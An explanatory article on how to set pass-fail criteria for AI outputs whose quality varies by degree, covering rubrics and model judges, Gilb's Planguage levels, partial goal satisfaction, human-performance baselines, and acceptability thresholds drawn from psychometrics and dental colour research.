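# Setting pass-fail criteria for AI outputs whose quality is a matter of degree

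## What it means to pass when quality comes in degrees

A pass-fail requirement for an AI system is a rule for deciding whether its output is good enough to use. The rule is easy to write when a task has one right answer, such as a sum or a date. Many tasks people now give AI systems have no single right answer, and the quality of the output ranges from poor to excellent with no clear dividing line.

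Each of these three AI outputs gets the main things right but has a flaw. A woman calls her bank from home, and noise-suppression software removes her dog's barking from the call. The clerk can follow every word, but the woman's voice sounds slightly metallic. A language model summarizes a medical trial for a hospital newsletter. Every sentence is true, but the summary omits the caveat that the trial enrolled nobody over 65. A shop's automated assistant answers a complaint about a late parcel. The refund and the date are correct, but the reply is brisk and contains no apology. Reasonable people could pass or fail any of the three, and most would first want to know what the call, the summary or the reply was for.

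### Why an exact expected answer cannot judge them

Programmers usually test software by comparing its output with an expected output written in advance. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* endorses exact matching for questions with an objectively correct answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. It also warns that matching text is brittle when valid answers vary. They vary a great deal when quality is a matter of degree; for example, two good summaries of the same trial might not share a sentence.

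Counting shared words is a looser test, but it can also misjudge quality. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, notes that word-overlap scores tend to fail when two texts say the same thing in different words, for instance when one writer abbreviates and another does not. The scores can also miss a change in meaning. If "in adults under 65" is deleted from a hundred-word summary, the other 96 words still match, but the reader may now believe something that the trial did not show. Audio is also hard to compare, because delaying a recording by a hundredth of a second changes nearly every number in the file without making a difference that a listener would notice.

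Even a perfect comparison of meaning would only identify differences, such as "slight metallic ring", "one caveat missing" and "no apology". Someone would still have to decide how much of each is too much, which is the main difficulty.

Missing caveats are a well-documented fault in model-written summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 such summaries with the scientific texts behind them. They looked for conclusions that were broader than in the source, such as a finding about the patients in a study restated as a claim about patients in general. Three of the models, all long since superseded, overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found the opposite fault in a related task. They asked models to revise paragraphs of research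 papers so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs analyzing results, GPT-6-astra's versions had 1.30 qualifications per 100 words with no basis in the source paragraph, compared with 0.04 in the originals. AI reviewers scored such rewrites higher, while human readers in a small study found them harder to read. So the number of caveats is a poor measure of a summary, and the verdict can depend on who is judging.

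### The basic terms

A *scale* is a defined way of measuring how much of a quality an output has. Listeners might rate the naturalness of the caller's voice from 1 to 5, or a checker might calculate the share of the trial's key facts that the summary covers. One output often needs several scales. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rate summaries from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence, a pattern that a right-or-wrong test could not have recorded.

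A *criterion* is one stated thing to check an output for, such as whether the summary gives the age range of the patients. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, with the possible grades and the weight for each. A rubric for the complaint reply might give two points for the correct refund, one for explaining the delay and one for an apology. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a software framework for this kind of grading, calls such rubrics analytic, as opposed to holistic rubrics, which yield a single overall score. The *judge* is the person or model that applies the criteria, and a *model judge* is a language model in that role.

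The *tolerance limit* is the worst true value of a quality that the requirement permits. For the phone call it might be a naturalness of 3.5 out of 5. The true value can differ from the measured one, since five listeners may give an average of 3.6 to a voice that a thousand listeners would put at 3.4. The term comes from engineering, where *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), treats an item as conforming when the true value of the measured property lies within the limits. The *pass mark* is the lowest combined score that passes. If the brisk reply explains the delay, it earns three of its four points, so it passes with a pass mark of three and fails with a pass mark of four.

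Judges make two kinds of mistakes. A *false pass* is an unacceptable output, or an unmet criterion, that the judge passes. For example, a model judge might give credit for an age range when the summary contains only the word "adults". A *false fail* is an acceptable output, or a met criterion, that the judge fails. The same judge might mark down a summary that contains "aged 18 to 64" because it lacks the phrase "under 65".

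### Four things that "it depends" can mean

People who are asked whether one of these outputs is acceptable usually say that it depends. They can mean four different things by this, and each needs a different remedy.

Quality may vary by degree. The metallic ring could be fainter or stronger even if everyone agreed on the purpose of the call and no listener were ever in doubt. In this case, the requirement needs a scale and a limit on it.

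The standard for passing may depend on the context of use, even when the quality is the same. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a program that searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, of which 190 contain one. It has found 95% of the images with signs, but more than half of what it returned is wrong. This can be good enough for people assembling a set of training images, since weeding 400 images is quicker than searching 1,000. A self-driving car with the same figures would brake for signs that do not exist, and nobody would have time to check. Berry concludes that the requirement should include the context of use, because without it nobody can judge from the figures whether the program is acceptable.

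The judge may be unsure. Suppose a hundred people are asked whether the tone of the brisk reply is acceptable, and they must answer yes or no. If fifty say yes, perhaps half of them find it fine and half find it rude, or perhaps all hundred think either answer is defensible and picked one because they had to. The count is the same in both cases. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate these two sources of disagreement and add lapses of attention as another. Instead of forcing a choice, they let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. More careful questions like this reduce the confusion about the reply, but they don't change how brisk it is.

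Finally, the system may succeed only some of the time. Anthropic gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts. The chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. The same system is therefore an excellent tool for an editor who picks the best of three draft summaries, but a bad one for a shop that sends one reply to each of three customers. Measuring a success rate requires repeated trials.

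### One output, or the whole system

Deciding whether a single output is acceptable, such as whether a reply can be sent to a customer, requires a different rule from deciding whether the system produces acceptable outputs often enough to be used. For example, a noise suppressor that handles 98 out of 100 calls well may meet the requirement for the system, even though a caller whose voice it made metallic had a bad call.

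The acceptable failure rate depends on how serious the failure is. In *Developing AI Products Part 3*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng suggests that a self-driving car might be allowed to bump a traffic cone at five miles an hour once every million miles, but not to hit a pedestrian at 20 miles an hour every 1,000 miles. A system-level requirement therefore often needs a separate rate for each kind of failure.

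The same judge can be good enough for estimating a failure rate but useless for filtering replies. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies are unacceptable, and the judge passes 40 of the bad ones and fails 40 of the good ones. It fails 100 replies in all, so its estimate of the failure rate, 10%, is exactly right. But as a filter, it lets 40 bad replies through to customers and holds back 40 good ones. Guerdan and colleagues therefore use different measures for the two jobs. For filtering, they count how often the judge's decision agrees with that of human raters. For estimating a rate, they take the difference between the judge's rate and the human raters' rate, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

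### Why the line is partly chosen

Defining a word like "brisk" solves only part of the problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has no clear boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague because there is no exact height at which it starts to apply. "Brisk" may mean short or cold. Whoever writes the requirement can specify cold, but still has to decide how cold.

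That remaining question is very old. The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, is usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. In the paradox, one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so no number of grains is a heap. The same argument would apply to 101 versions of the phone call, numbered 0 to 100, each with slightly more metallic ring than the one before, in steps so small that nobody can tell neighbors apart.

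1. Version 0 is acceptable.
2. If any version is acceptable, so is the next one, since nobody can hear the difference.
3. Therefore version 100, in which the voice barely sounds human, is acceptable.

The same reasoning, started from version 100, makes version 0 unacceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument needs only an ordered series, neighbors that differ slightly or not at all to an observer, and a word that is true of the first item and false of the last. A companion argument concludes that if version 0 is acceptable and version 100 is not, some acceptable version must be next to an unacceptable one. A line therefore seems necessary, but wherever we draw it, the similarity of the versions on either side calls it into question.

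Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. Epistemicists hold that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where, so the second step is false at one undiscoverable point. Most other theories posit a borderline region in which there is no fact about which version is the last acceptable one. Someone writing a requirement does not have to settle this dispute. On either view, no amount of listening will reveal that acceptability ends between versions 61 and 62, so a limit set there is someone's choice.

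Evidence still narrows the choice a good deal. Nobody could defend a limit at version 2 or version 98. Between the clear cases, judgments tend to shift gradually. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, models "tall" with a threshold that varies around 180 centimeters with a standard deviation of 5. On that model, the chance that a man counts as tall is about 16% at 175 centimeters, 50% at 180 and 84% at 185. Researchers can measure such a curve for a defect in sound, but whether a requirement should set its limit at the 50% point or the 90% point depends on the limit's purpose. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, the legal scholar Kolber (2021) imagines a hundred women lined up by height and someone who must mark where the tall ones begin. The task makes little sense until that person learns whether "tall" means able to reach a certain shelf or able to play professional basketball.

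### When a line is worth having

Many decisions have only two options. A company either releases a new version or holds it back. A customer under contract either owes the payment or doesn't, and both parties need a rule that gives them the same answer. A hospital has to decide whether summaries may reach patients without a doctor's review. A missing caveat can hurt a patient, so the staff need a clearer instruction than "fairly safe".

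A fixed pass mark also protects against slow decline. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a dieter who does not care about the difference one chocolate will make. Similarly, a team that compares each release only with the previous one, and accepts a loss of 0.1 on a five-point scale each time, will have lost a full point after ten releases without ever approving a noticeable drop.

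When the response to an output can also vary by degree, a grade alone is often better than a pass-fail verdict. Kolber calls a rule smooth when a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the consequence, and bumpy when a small change sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes none. Under a smooth rule, a slightly misplaced line does only slight damage. If a contract pays nothing at a rating of 3.9 and the full fee at 4.0, a trivial measurement error puts the whole fee in dispute. Taking a little off the price for each tenth of a point avoids this. Grades also help people choose between systems or fix an output. A developer comparing two noise suppressors learns more from scores of 4.4 and 3.7 than from two passes, and an editor who will read the summary anyway can do more with "age limit missing" than with "fail". Even when a verdict is necessary, the grades are worth recording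 with it. Berry asks what should happen when one measure just misses its threshold and all the others beat theirs, and nobody could identify such a case from a record that only said "fail".

Three fields have methods for setting a pass mark on a continuous scale. Engineers set tolerance limits on a measurable property and often accept only items that measure somewhat better than the limit, leaving a guard band for measurement error. Perception researchers present people with defects of different sizes and record the size at which a specified share of them notice the defect or no longer accept it. Evaluators of language models write rubrics, and human or model judges grade each output against them, so they can assess qualities such as tone that no instrument measures.

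## Stating the requirement as levels on a scale

A requirement such as "the summary should be good" gives a tester nothing to check. The consultant Tom Gilb, in an interview titled *Tom Gilb Q7* (2014), describes the repair as two steps: define a scale of measure, then define some useful numeric points on it. Each step involves several decisions. For the hospital newsletter they might go like this:

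1. Name the quality. "Good" could refer to accuracy, completeness or ease of reading. Suppose the hospital is worried about completeness.
2. Define the scale. A doctor lists ten key facts about each trial before seeing any summary, and the scale is the number of those facts that the summary conveys correctly.
3. Choose the way of measuring. Two nurses independently compare each summary with the list, and a third settles any disagreement.
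4. State the conditions of use. The summaries have at most 150 words, the readers have no medical training, and no doctor checks the text before it goes out.
5. Set more than one level, such as the worst acceptable result and the result to aim for.

Gilb (2008), in *Quality Manifesto*, points out that many quality words name a whole set of qualities. He splits maintainability into the hours needed to notice a fault, assign someone to it, analyze it and so on, each with its own scale. He also counts a requirement that names a design instead of a level as a major defect. "The summarizer shall check its draft twice" would be such a requirement, since a system can check its draft twice and still omit the age limit.

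### Planguage

Gilb's notation for such statements is called Planguage. The *Scale* defines the quantity being measured and its unit, and the *Meter* is how it is measured. The writer marks levels on the scale: *Past* for what users have now, *Tolerable* for the worst acceptable result, *Goal* for the planned target and *Wish* for an ideal level that nobody has budgeted for. *Tolerable* corresponds to the tolerance limit.

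Gilb and Brodie, in *What's Wrong With Agile Methods*, give an example from Confirmit, a Norwegian company's survey software. Setting up a typical market research report took users 65 minutes. The team set the Tolerable level at 35 minutes and the Goal level at 25. They expected one new feature to save 20 minutes, which would have left the task at 45. It saved 38, leaving 27, and a few more hours of work brought the time down to 20.

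With a single pass mark at 25 minutes, results of 45 and 27 would both have failed. With two levels, 45 is unacceptable, while 27 is good enough to use and close enough to the goal to justify a few more hours. Gilb and Brodie also express progress as a share of the distance from Past to Goal, so 27 minutes is 38/40, or 95%. That percentage can mislead on its own, because the Tolerable level lies 75% of the way to the goal and a product reported as "70% of the way there" would still be unacceptable.

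Writers use the keywords differently. Karl Wiegers and Joy Beatty, in Modern Analyst's *Specifying Quality Requirements With Planguage*, treat Goal as the minimum acceptable level and add Stretch and Wish above it. Gilb's 2008 template uses Fail where the Confirmit example uses Tolerable. A specification therefore has to state which level determines whether an output passes.

The scale needs the same care. Wiegers and Beatty give the example of the time a program takes to display an accounting report, measured from the keypress to the *beginning* of the display. A user who counts until the whole report is visible could insist that the program fails while its developer insists that it passes. Wiegers and Beatty concede that requirements in this form are much bulkier than ordinary ones.

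One scale can have several meters. To measure the time needed to learn a task, Gilb suggests weekly trials with two users during development, an acceptance test with 200 users over 60 days, and then a 2% sample in normal operation. The hospital could similarly use a model judge to count key facts every week and use the nurses only for the release decision.

### One scale, two contexts

Gilb also allows different levels for different users. In one of his examples, a top manager should take five minutes to learn to get a report, while an offshore clerk may take an hour to learn to create an account. The table below does the same for summaries of medical trials. Besides the newsletter, the hospital has a weekly digest that helps doctors choose which trials to read in full. The numbers are invented, and a real hospital would need evidence of what levels its readers would accept.

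| | Newsletter for patients | Digest for doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Key facts conveyed correctly, out of ten | Key facts conveyed correctly, out of ten |
| Meter | Two nurses check each summary against the list | Two doctors check each summary against the list |
| Conditions | Up to 150 words; readers rarely see the trial itself | Up to 60 words; readers open the trial before acting on it |
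| Past | 7 | 5 |
| Tolerable | 9 | 5 |
| Goal | 10 | 7 |
| Wish | 10, in under 100 words | 9 |

A summary with seven of the ten facts is unacceptable in the newsletter but meets the goal for the digest. The table counts all facts equally, so a newsletter summary that omits only the age limit would score nine and be tolerable. If the age limit matters more than the other facts, it needs its own requirement.

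### Goals that a system meets only part of the time

The levels above apply to one summary. For the whole system, someone must also decide how often a summary may fall short. *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2004) presents a method for this, developed using the London ambulance service. The service's goal was to get an ambulance to every urgent incident within 14 minutes of the first call, which no service can always achieve.

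They attach two things to such a goal. A *quality variable* is a measurable quantity that varies from case to case, together with the set of cases it covers. In their example it is the time from the first report to the arrival of the first ambulance, over all reported incidents. An *objective function* is a quantity to maximize or minimize, with a target. The service had two, which came from government standards:

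- P(response time ≤ 14 minutes): target 95%, current value 80%
- P(response time ≤ 8 minutes): target 50%, current value 35%

Setting two objectives for one variable constrains how its values are distributed. A service that always took 13 minutes would meet the first objective but fail the second. The hospital could likewise require that 95% of newsletter summaries convey at least nine facts and that 60% convey all ten.

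The method then connects the goal to its parts through equations. Response time is the time to mobilize an ambulance, plus the expected travel time, plus any delay on the way. An incident goes unanswered if nobody mobilizes an ambulance, or if the ambulance goes to the wrong place or never arrives. Given estimates for the parts, the equations yield the chance of meeting the goal. Using invented but plausible estimates, Letier and van Lamsweerde calculated that the old paper-based system would reach 84% of incidents within 14 minutes, a partly automated one 93% and a more fully automated one 95%. The last figure fell to 90% when they assumed more errors in that system's information about ambulances and more failed mobilizations. They offer such numbers for comparing designs, not as accurate forecasts.

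The equations also work in the other direction, from a target for the whole to a requirement on a part. Suppose that the hospital wants the age limit to appear in 95% of summaries. Its system works in two steps: the first takes notes from the trial report, and the second writes the summary from the notes. The first step misses the age limit in 4% of trials, and the second drops it in 3% of the summaries it writes. If these failures are independent, then

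P(age limit appears) = (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.03) = 93.1%,

which is too low even though each step alone exceeds 95%. If the first step cannot be improved, the second must succeed with probability 0.95/0.96, so it may drop the age limit at most 1.04% of the time. A vague wish for complete summaries has become a testable requirement on one component.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. In a second case, a pump control system for a mine, Letier and van Lamsweerde found that their design used the same water sensor to start the pump and to raise the alarm if the pump failed, so one broken sensor would have disabled both. Suppose the hospital adds a checker that catches four out of five missing age limits. If it catches all kinds of omission equally well, the failure rate falls from 6.9% to 1.4%. But if the checker reads the same notes as the writer, it cannot detect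 anything missing from the notes. The first step's 4% failure rate then remains, and the total is 4.6%, more than three times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

### Softgoals and fuzzy requirements

Other researchers have tried to represent vague goals without first making them measurable. A *softgoal* is a goal with no clear-cut criterion of success, such as "fast intervention". Analysts break it into smaller softgoals and mark how each design option affects them, from very positive (++) to very negative (−−). This can be useful early in a project, when nobody yet knows what to measure. But as Letier and van Lamsweerde object, when the marks are combined, you often can't tell whether the main goal is met. Replacing the marks with numbers doesn't help much, because a satisfaction score of 0.7 corresponds to nothing in the world, and nobody can check whether the weights behind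 it were right, even after the system is running. Anyone with a log of calls can check whether 95% of ambulances arrived within 14 minutes.

In *RELAX*, Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues describe a language for specifying systems that must adapt while running, such as a smart home. It includes phrases like "as many as possible" and "as close as possible to". For instance, a smart fridge must suggest a diet plan with total calories as close as possible to the daily ideal. The phrases are based on fuzzy logic, in which something can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. In their example of "roughly 2", the number 2.0 belongs fully, the degree falls steadily to 0 at 1.5 and 2.5, and anything outside that range does not belong. They argue that probability alone is insufficient because it can express the chance of meeting a time limit but not uncertainty about what the limit is.

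This leaves the hardest part of a pass-fail decision undone. If satisfaction of "roughly 150 words" falls linearly to zero at 100 and 200 words, a 170-word summary satisfies the requirement to degree 0.6, and someone still has to decide whether 0.6 passes. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) criticizes RELAX because it only lets one claim a degree of satisfaction. The objection is weaker for the use Whittle and colleagues had in mind. When a smart home must divide limited resources between the fridge and an emergency call, some requirements may have to give way, and their method makes the engineer separate those from the ones that must always hold. That separation is useful even where the fuzzy logic isn't. In a reply to a customer, for example, the refund must be correct, but the length can vary.

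Li, Horkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology*, offer a way to keep some flexibility and still get a testable statement. One of them, John Mylopoulos, had helped to develop softgoals. They distinguish three ways to relax a requirement:

- by the share of cases that must meet it, as when a website must be available 99.5% of the time;
- by how nearly each case must meet it, as when 5.7 seconds might do instead of 5;
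- by the share of observers who must agree that it holds, as when 80% of users must find an interface appealing.

Agreement among observers suits tone especially well. "Replies shall be courteous" could become "for 95% of replies, at least 80% of surveyed customers agree that the reply is courteous". The first percentage sets how many replies must pass, and the second sets how many customers must agree for a reply to pass. Raising one does not make up for lowering the other. Such statements seem to be rare in practice. Li and colleagues obtained 481 separate statements from 370 requirements in 15 software projects, and judged 143 of them vague and 86 practically impossible to satisfy. Only 16 statements referred, even implicitly, to agreement among observers.

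### Taking human performance as the level

All these methods need a number, and one source is how well people do the same task. Berry proposes this for tasks that nobody can fully specify, such as recognizing a stop sign. His main measures are *recall*, the share of correct items the system finds, and *precision*, the share of the items it returns that are correct. Several experts classify the same images, and each expert's results are compared with an agreed set of answers. Their average recall and precision are the "humanly achievable" levels, which Berry guesses are about 99% for stop signs.

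How these levels apply depends on what the program is used for. The stop-sign program described earlier had a recall of 95% and a precision of 47.5%. A self-driving car would have to match people on both measures. For collecting training images, Berry requires only that recall is above the human level after people have removed the mistakes, and that removing them takes less time than doing the whole job by hand.

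*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance to set the range of conditions that a system must cope with. Its rule is that if a change in an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the system's. The researchers put changes such as frost, blur and noise on a common scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no visible loss of quality. About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. The researchers looked for the point on the scale at which human accuracy fell significantly. For frost, this was 0.84 with ordinary photographs but 0.61 with a set of very small, blurry ones, so a limit measured on one kind of image does not carry over to another.

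Up to that point, the system's accuracy on altered images must be at least as high as on the originals. A second version of the rule requires only that the system's answers stay as consistent as they are under the slightest changes, so testers don't need to know the right answers. That version could be adapted to summaries. Rewording a trial report should not change the facts in its summary if a careful reader would take the same facts from both wordings.

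None of the 13 image models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though the shortfalls were often tiny. For one widely used model, ResNet50, visual noise lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, and allowing for sampling error, the drop could have been about 1.5 points. ResNet50 failed because the rule permits no drop, and it would have passed with a tolerance of two points. The researchers used human data to decide how much noise the test should include, but they chose the size of the permitted drop themselves.

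### Where the human level is a poor guide

Berry's argument for using human performance as the required level is that a system that does at least as well as people makes matters no worse than leaving the task to them. That can justify replacing people with the system, but if people do the task badly, it doesn't show that the result is good enough. He mentions a start-up whose software makes life-critical medical decisions that are hard for humans because so much data bears on them. If doctors found 60% of the relevant warning signs, a system that found 61% would pass, even though it missed the other 39%.

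When people disagree, it's unclear whose performance counts. Suppose that five editors summarize the same trials and convey, on average, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 of the ten key facts. A system that conveys eight matches the mean, but a hospital that employs the best editor would notice a decline. For tone, there may be no agreed answers against which to measure anyone's accuracy. The requirement can still compare the system with people by acceptance, for instance that customers accept the assistant's replies at least as often as those of experienced staff.

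A human level can also be too low because models have passed it. In the summary ratings by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues described earlier, two models beat human writers on coherence but not on informativeness or faithfulness, so a human-level requirement would be trivial on one scale and demanding on another. Results can also differ between test conditions. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that neural networks had surpassed human accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. But they found that the networks lagged further behind people on degraded images than earlier tests had indicated. An overall score above the human one therefore doesn't show that a system beats people in the conditions that matter.

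If a model is clearly better than people, using human performance as the pass mark would let a new version get much worse and still pass. A Planguage specification can also record the Past level, so the team can base the Tolerable level on that instead. For example, if the current system finds 99.9% of stop signs and people find 99%, the team can set Tolerable at 99.9% and keep the human figure as background.

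### Does a number promise too much?

Some testers distrust attempts to quantify quality. An article on Satisfice, the website of the software tester James Bach, argues that quality cannot be measured objectively and comprehensively, and that software teams often use numbers to make an irrational process look scientific. Gilb disagrees. His handbook *QUANTeer* states that there is no such thing as "it cannot be quantified". When an audience doubted that anyone could quantify music, he responded with a talk, and his slides, *Quality Quantification for Quality Engineering* (2013), include a pop song with a score of 8.9 out of 10.

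The song's score is a real measurement of something, probably how much certain listeners liked it, and it could help a radio station choose what to play. But it does not measure how good the song is in every respect, and nobody could repeat the measurement without knowing who the listeners were and what they were asked. Gilb's better-known reply is more modest. *Gilb's Trap* (2003) presents it as the law that anything you need to quantify can be measured in some way that is better than not measuring it at all. The essay accepts the law but warns that it hides enough complexity to overwhelm a project.

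Gilb himself points out some of the limitations. In *Quality Manifesto* he dismisses the numbers in a rival method as too subjective and undefined, and warns that even a measured effect may not generalize or last. Gilb and Brodie likewise acknowledge that nobody measured the Confirmit results with statistical accuracy. This matters little for a fall from 65 minutes to 20, but it would matter a great deal for a result of 34 minutes against a limit of 35.

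A level can also be more precise than its scale. With ten key facts, a limit of 85% is in practice a limit of nine, because a summary can't convey eight and a half facts. And if the two nurses regularly differ by two facts when they check the same summary, the hospital should rewrite the list of facts before debating whether the limit should be eight or nine.

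## Finding the point at which people stop accepting

No evidence supported the levels in the hospital's table. The perception researchers' method can provide that evidence, and dental and video researchers already use the method to set quality limits.

### Measuring the curve

For the metallic ring on the phone call, the procedure might be:

1. Take a clean recording and make copies with the ring at strengths from 0 (none) to 5 (severe).
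2. Tell the listeners what the call is for, and play them the copies in random order, including several with no ring.
3. After each copy, ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Would you accept this sound on a call to your bank?"
4. Plot the share of listeners who accept against the strength of the ring.
5. Fit a smooth curve to the points, and read off the strength at which a chosen share still accept.

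The curve is usually S-shaped. Nearly everyone accepts the faintest ring, acceptance drops quickly over a middle range, and hardly anyone accepts the strongest. Researchers call this a psychometric curve and often fit it with the logistic formula:

A(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((x − m)/s))

A(x) is the share who accept a defect of size x, and m is the size that half of them accept. The spread, s, is small if acceptance collapses suddenly and large if it fades gradually. Solving for x gives the largest defect that a share p will accept:

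x = m − s × ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the listeners' 50% point is 2.5 and the spread is 0.5. For 90% acceptance, ln(0.9/0.1) is about 2.2, so the limit is 2.5 − 0.5 × 2.2, or 1.4. Other choices give very different limits from the same data:

| Share who must accept | Strongest permitted ring |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 |
| 75% | 1.95 |
| 90% | 1.40 |
| 95% | 1.03 |
| 99% | 0.20 |

A published 50% point is not enough to work out a stricter limit, because that limit also depends on the spread. With the same 50% point and a spread of 1.0, the limit for 90% acceptance would be 0.3.

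Stricter limits are also harder to measure. If 40 people judge a ring that half of all listeners would accept, the standard error of the measured share is about 8 percentage points. The curve is steep there, so an error of that size moves the estimated limit by only 0.16. At the 90% point the standard error falls to about 5 points, but the curve is much flatter, so the limit moves by 0.26. This is a good reason for researchers to report the 50% point, but it doesn't help a bank decide how many unhappy callers to tolerate.

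### Noticing a defect and refusing it

Asking "Did you hear a ring?" gives a detection threshold, while asking "Would you accept it?" gives an acceptability threshold. Dental researchers have measured both for color, because a crown has to match the teeth beside it. They express the difference between two colors as a single number, ΔE, which is 0 when the colors are identical. The older CIELAB formula describes each color by its lightness and its positions between green and red and between blue and yellow, then takes the straight-line distance between the two colors. The newer CIEDE2000 formula adjusts that distance according to where the colors lie, so the two formulas give different numbers for the same pair.

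Paravina, Ghinea and colleagues (2015), in *Color Difference Thresholds in Dentistry*, recruited 175 observers across seven sites, with five dentists, five dental students, five auxiliaries, five technicians and five lay people at each. The observers compared 60 pairs of ceramic samples, from light to dark, in a viewing booth. Half of them noticed a color difference of 0.8 on the CIEDE2000 scale, and half still accepted a difference of 1.8. The corresponding CIELAB figures were 1.2 and 2.7.

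These numbers have become standard limits. A technical report from the International Organization for Standardization recommends them, according to *Validation of a Hyperspectral Imaging System for Color Measurement*. *Color Stability and Surface Roughness of Two Restorative Material–Production Systems* uses them to sort the color changes caused by toothbrushing into three bands: imperceptible below 0.8, perceptible but acceptable up to 1.8, and unacceptable above that.

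Other experiments have given quite different answers. Delwin Lindsey, a psychologist at Ohio State University, and a colleague had ten people judge 500 on-screen presentations of faces whose two front teeth differed in color. According to *Can gingival color influence tooth shade perceptions?*, an article on the dental news site DrBicuspid, the threshold for noticing a difference was mostly indistinguishable from the threshold for finding it unacceptable, and Lindsey concluded that people did not accept the differences they could see. Observers were also less sensitive to a lighter tooth in a portrait of a white person than to any other combination of color change and portrait.

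In the same article, R. Duane Douglas, a professor of dentistry, objects that a picture has no translucency and can't be viewed from another angle, and suspects that people judge a picture more harshly than a tooth in a patient's mouth. An earlier experiment, *Intraoral determination of the tolerance of dentists*, used a denture in which one front tooth could be swapped for ten others that mismatched to varying degrees. Half of the 28 dentists noticed a CIELAB color difference of 2.6, but the difference had to reach 5.5 before half would have remade the tooth.

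Part of the disagreement may come from what people have to do after they reject something. A dentist who rejects a tooth has to make another, but a person judging one on a screen does not. Similarly, a caller who hangs up has to call the bank again, while a listener who says in a survey that a ring is unacceptable has nothing more to do.

The threshold also depends on the samples. In *Chroma-dependence of CIEDE2000 acceptability thresholds for dentistry* (Tejada Casado, Pérez Gómez and colleagues, 2023), 40 dentists and lay people judged 144 pairs of dental resins, divided into three groups by color saturation. The acceptability threshold was 2.84 for the least saturated group, 2.31 for the middle group and 1.80 for the most saturated. A difference of 2.5 would therefore satisfy most observers in a grayish tooth but not in a yellowish one, even though the CIEDE2000 formula already adjusts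 for the region of color. A limit on the metallic ring might similarly depend on whether the voice is high or low, so the test recordings should cover the kinds of voices the software will process.

The choice of defect sizes can also move a threshold. Schussler, Kawakami and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptibility and Acceptability Thresholds for Color Differences in Ceramic Shade Tabs*, showed 22 pairs of ceramic tabs to 20 dentists and 20 patients. The thresholds for detection and acceptability were 2.29 and 2.41 for dentists, and 2.27 and 2.83 for patients. The detection thresholds are nearly three times the one Paravina and colleagues measured. But most of the pairs differed by less than 1 or more than 2.3, so the fitted threshold depends heavily on the few pairs in between, where people begin to notice a difference.

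### Why some of the items should have no defect

In that experiment, eight pairs of tabs had matching shade labels, yet on average about 20% of patients reported a difference between them. A few may have seen a real one, since tabs with the same label differed slightly when measured. But nobody reported a difference in the matched pair with the largest measured gap. Much of the 20% was therefore probably guessing or expectation, since people who know they are in a test of color differences tend to find some.

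A simple correction treats these false alarms as guesses. If a share g of people say yes when there is no defect and a share p say yes when there is one, the share who really noticed is

(p − g) / (1 − g).

If 20% of responses to defect-free items are "yes" (g = 20%), then when 50% of people say yes to a defective item, only 37.5% have noticed the defect. Half have noticed it when 60% say yes. Without defect-free items in the test, g would be unknown and the estimated detection threshold would be too low.

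Signal detection theory gives a better account of what people are doing. It assumes that impressions vary even when the sound is the same, and that a listener says yes whenever the impression exceeds some personal cutoff. An eager listener has a low cutoff and a cautious one has a high cutoff, although both may hear equally well. To separate hearing from eagerness, researchers calculate

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

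where H is the share of defective items on which the listener says yes, F is the share of clean items on which the listener says yes, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose Ana reports a ring in 69% of the calls that have a faint one and in 31% of the clean calls. Ben reports it in 50% and 16%. Ana's d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5), and Ben's is 0 − (−1), so both equal 1. Ana catches more rings only because she says yes more readily. A detection threshold set where d′ reaches 1 would be the same for both of them.

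For acceptability, this correction would remove what the team wants to know, which is where people place the cutoff between a tolerable and an intolerable ring. That cutoff should move when the call is more important. The clean items are still necessary, but to show how many people reject an output for reasons unrelated to the defect. If 5% of listeners reject the call even with no ring because they dislike the caller's voice, at most 95% will accept any version. To reach 90% overall, the ring must then be faint enough for about 94.7% of the remaining listeners to accept, which lowers the limit in the example from 1.40 to 1.05.

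### Half the users reject an output at the limit

*Precision of a Reflectance Spectrophotometer in Measuring Anterior Tooth Color* (2018) defines the usual dental limit as the point at which half the observers would accept the restoration and half would replace it because of its color. Many patients would be surprised that a crown that just meets this limit counts as "clinically acceptable."

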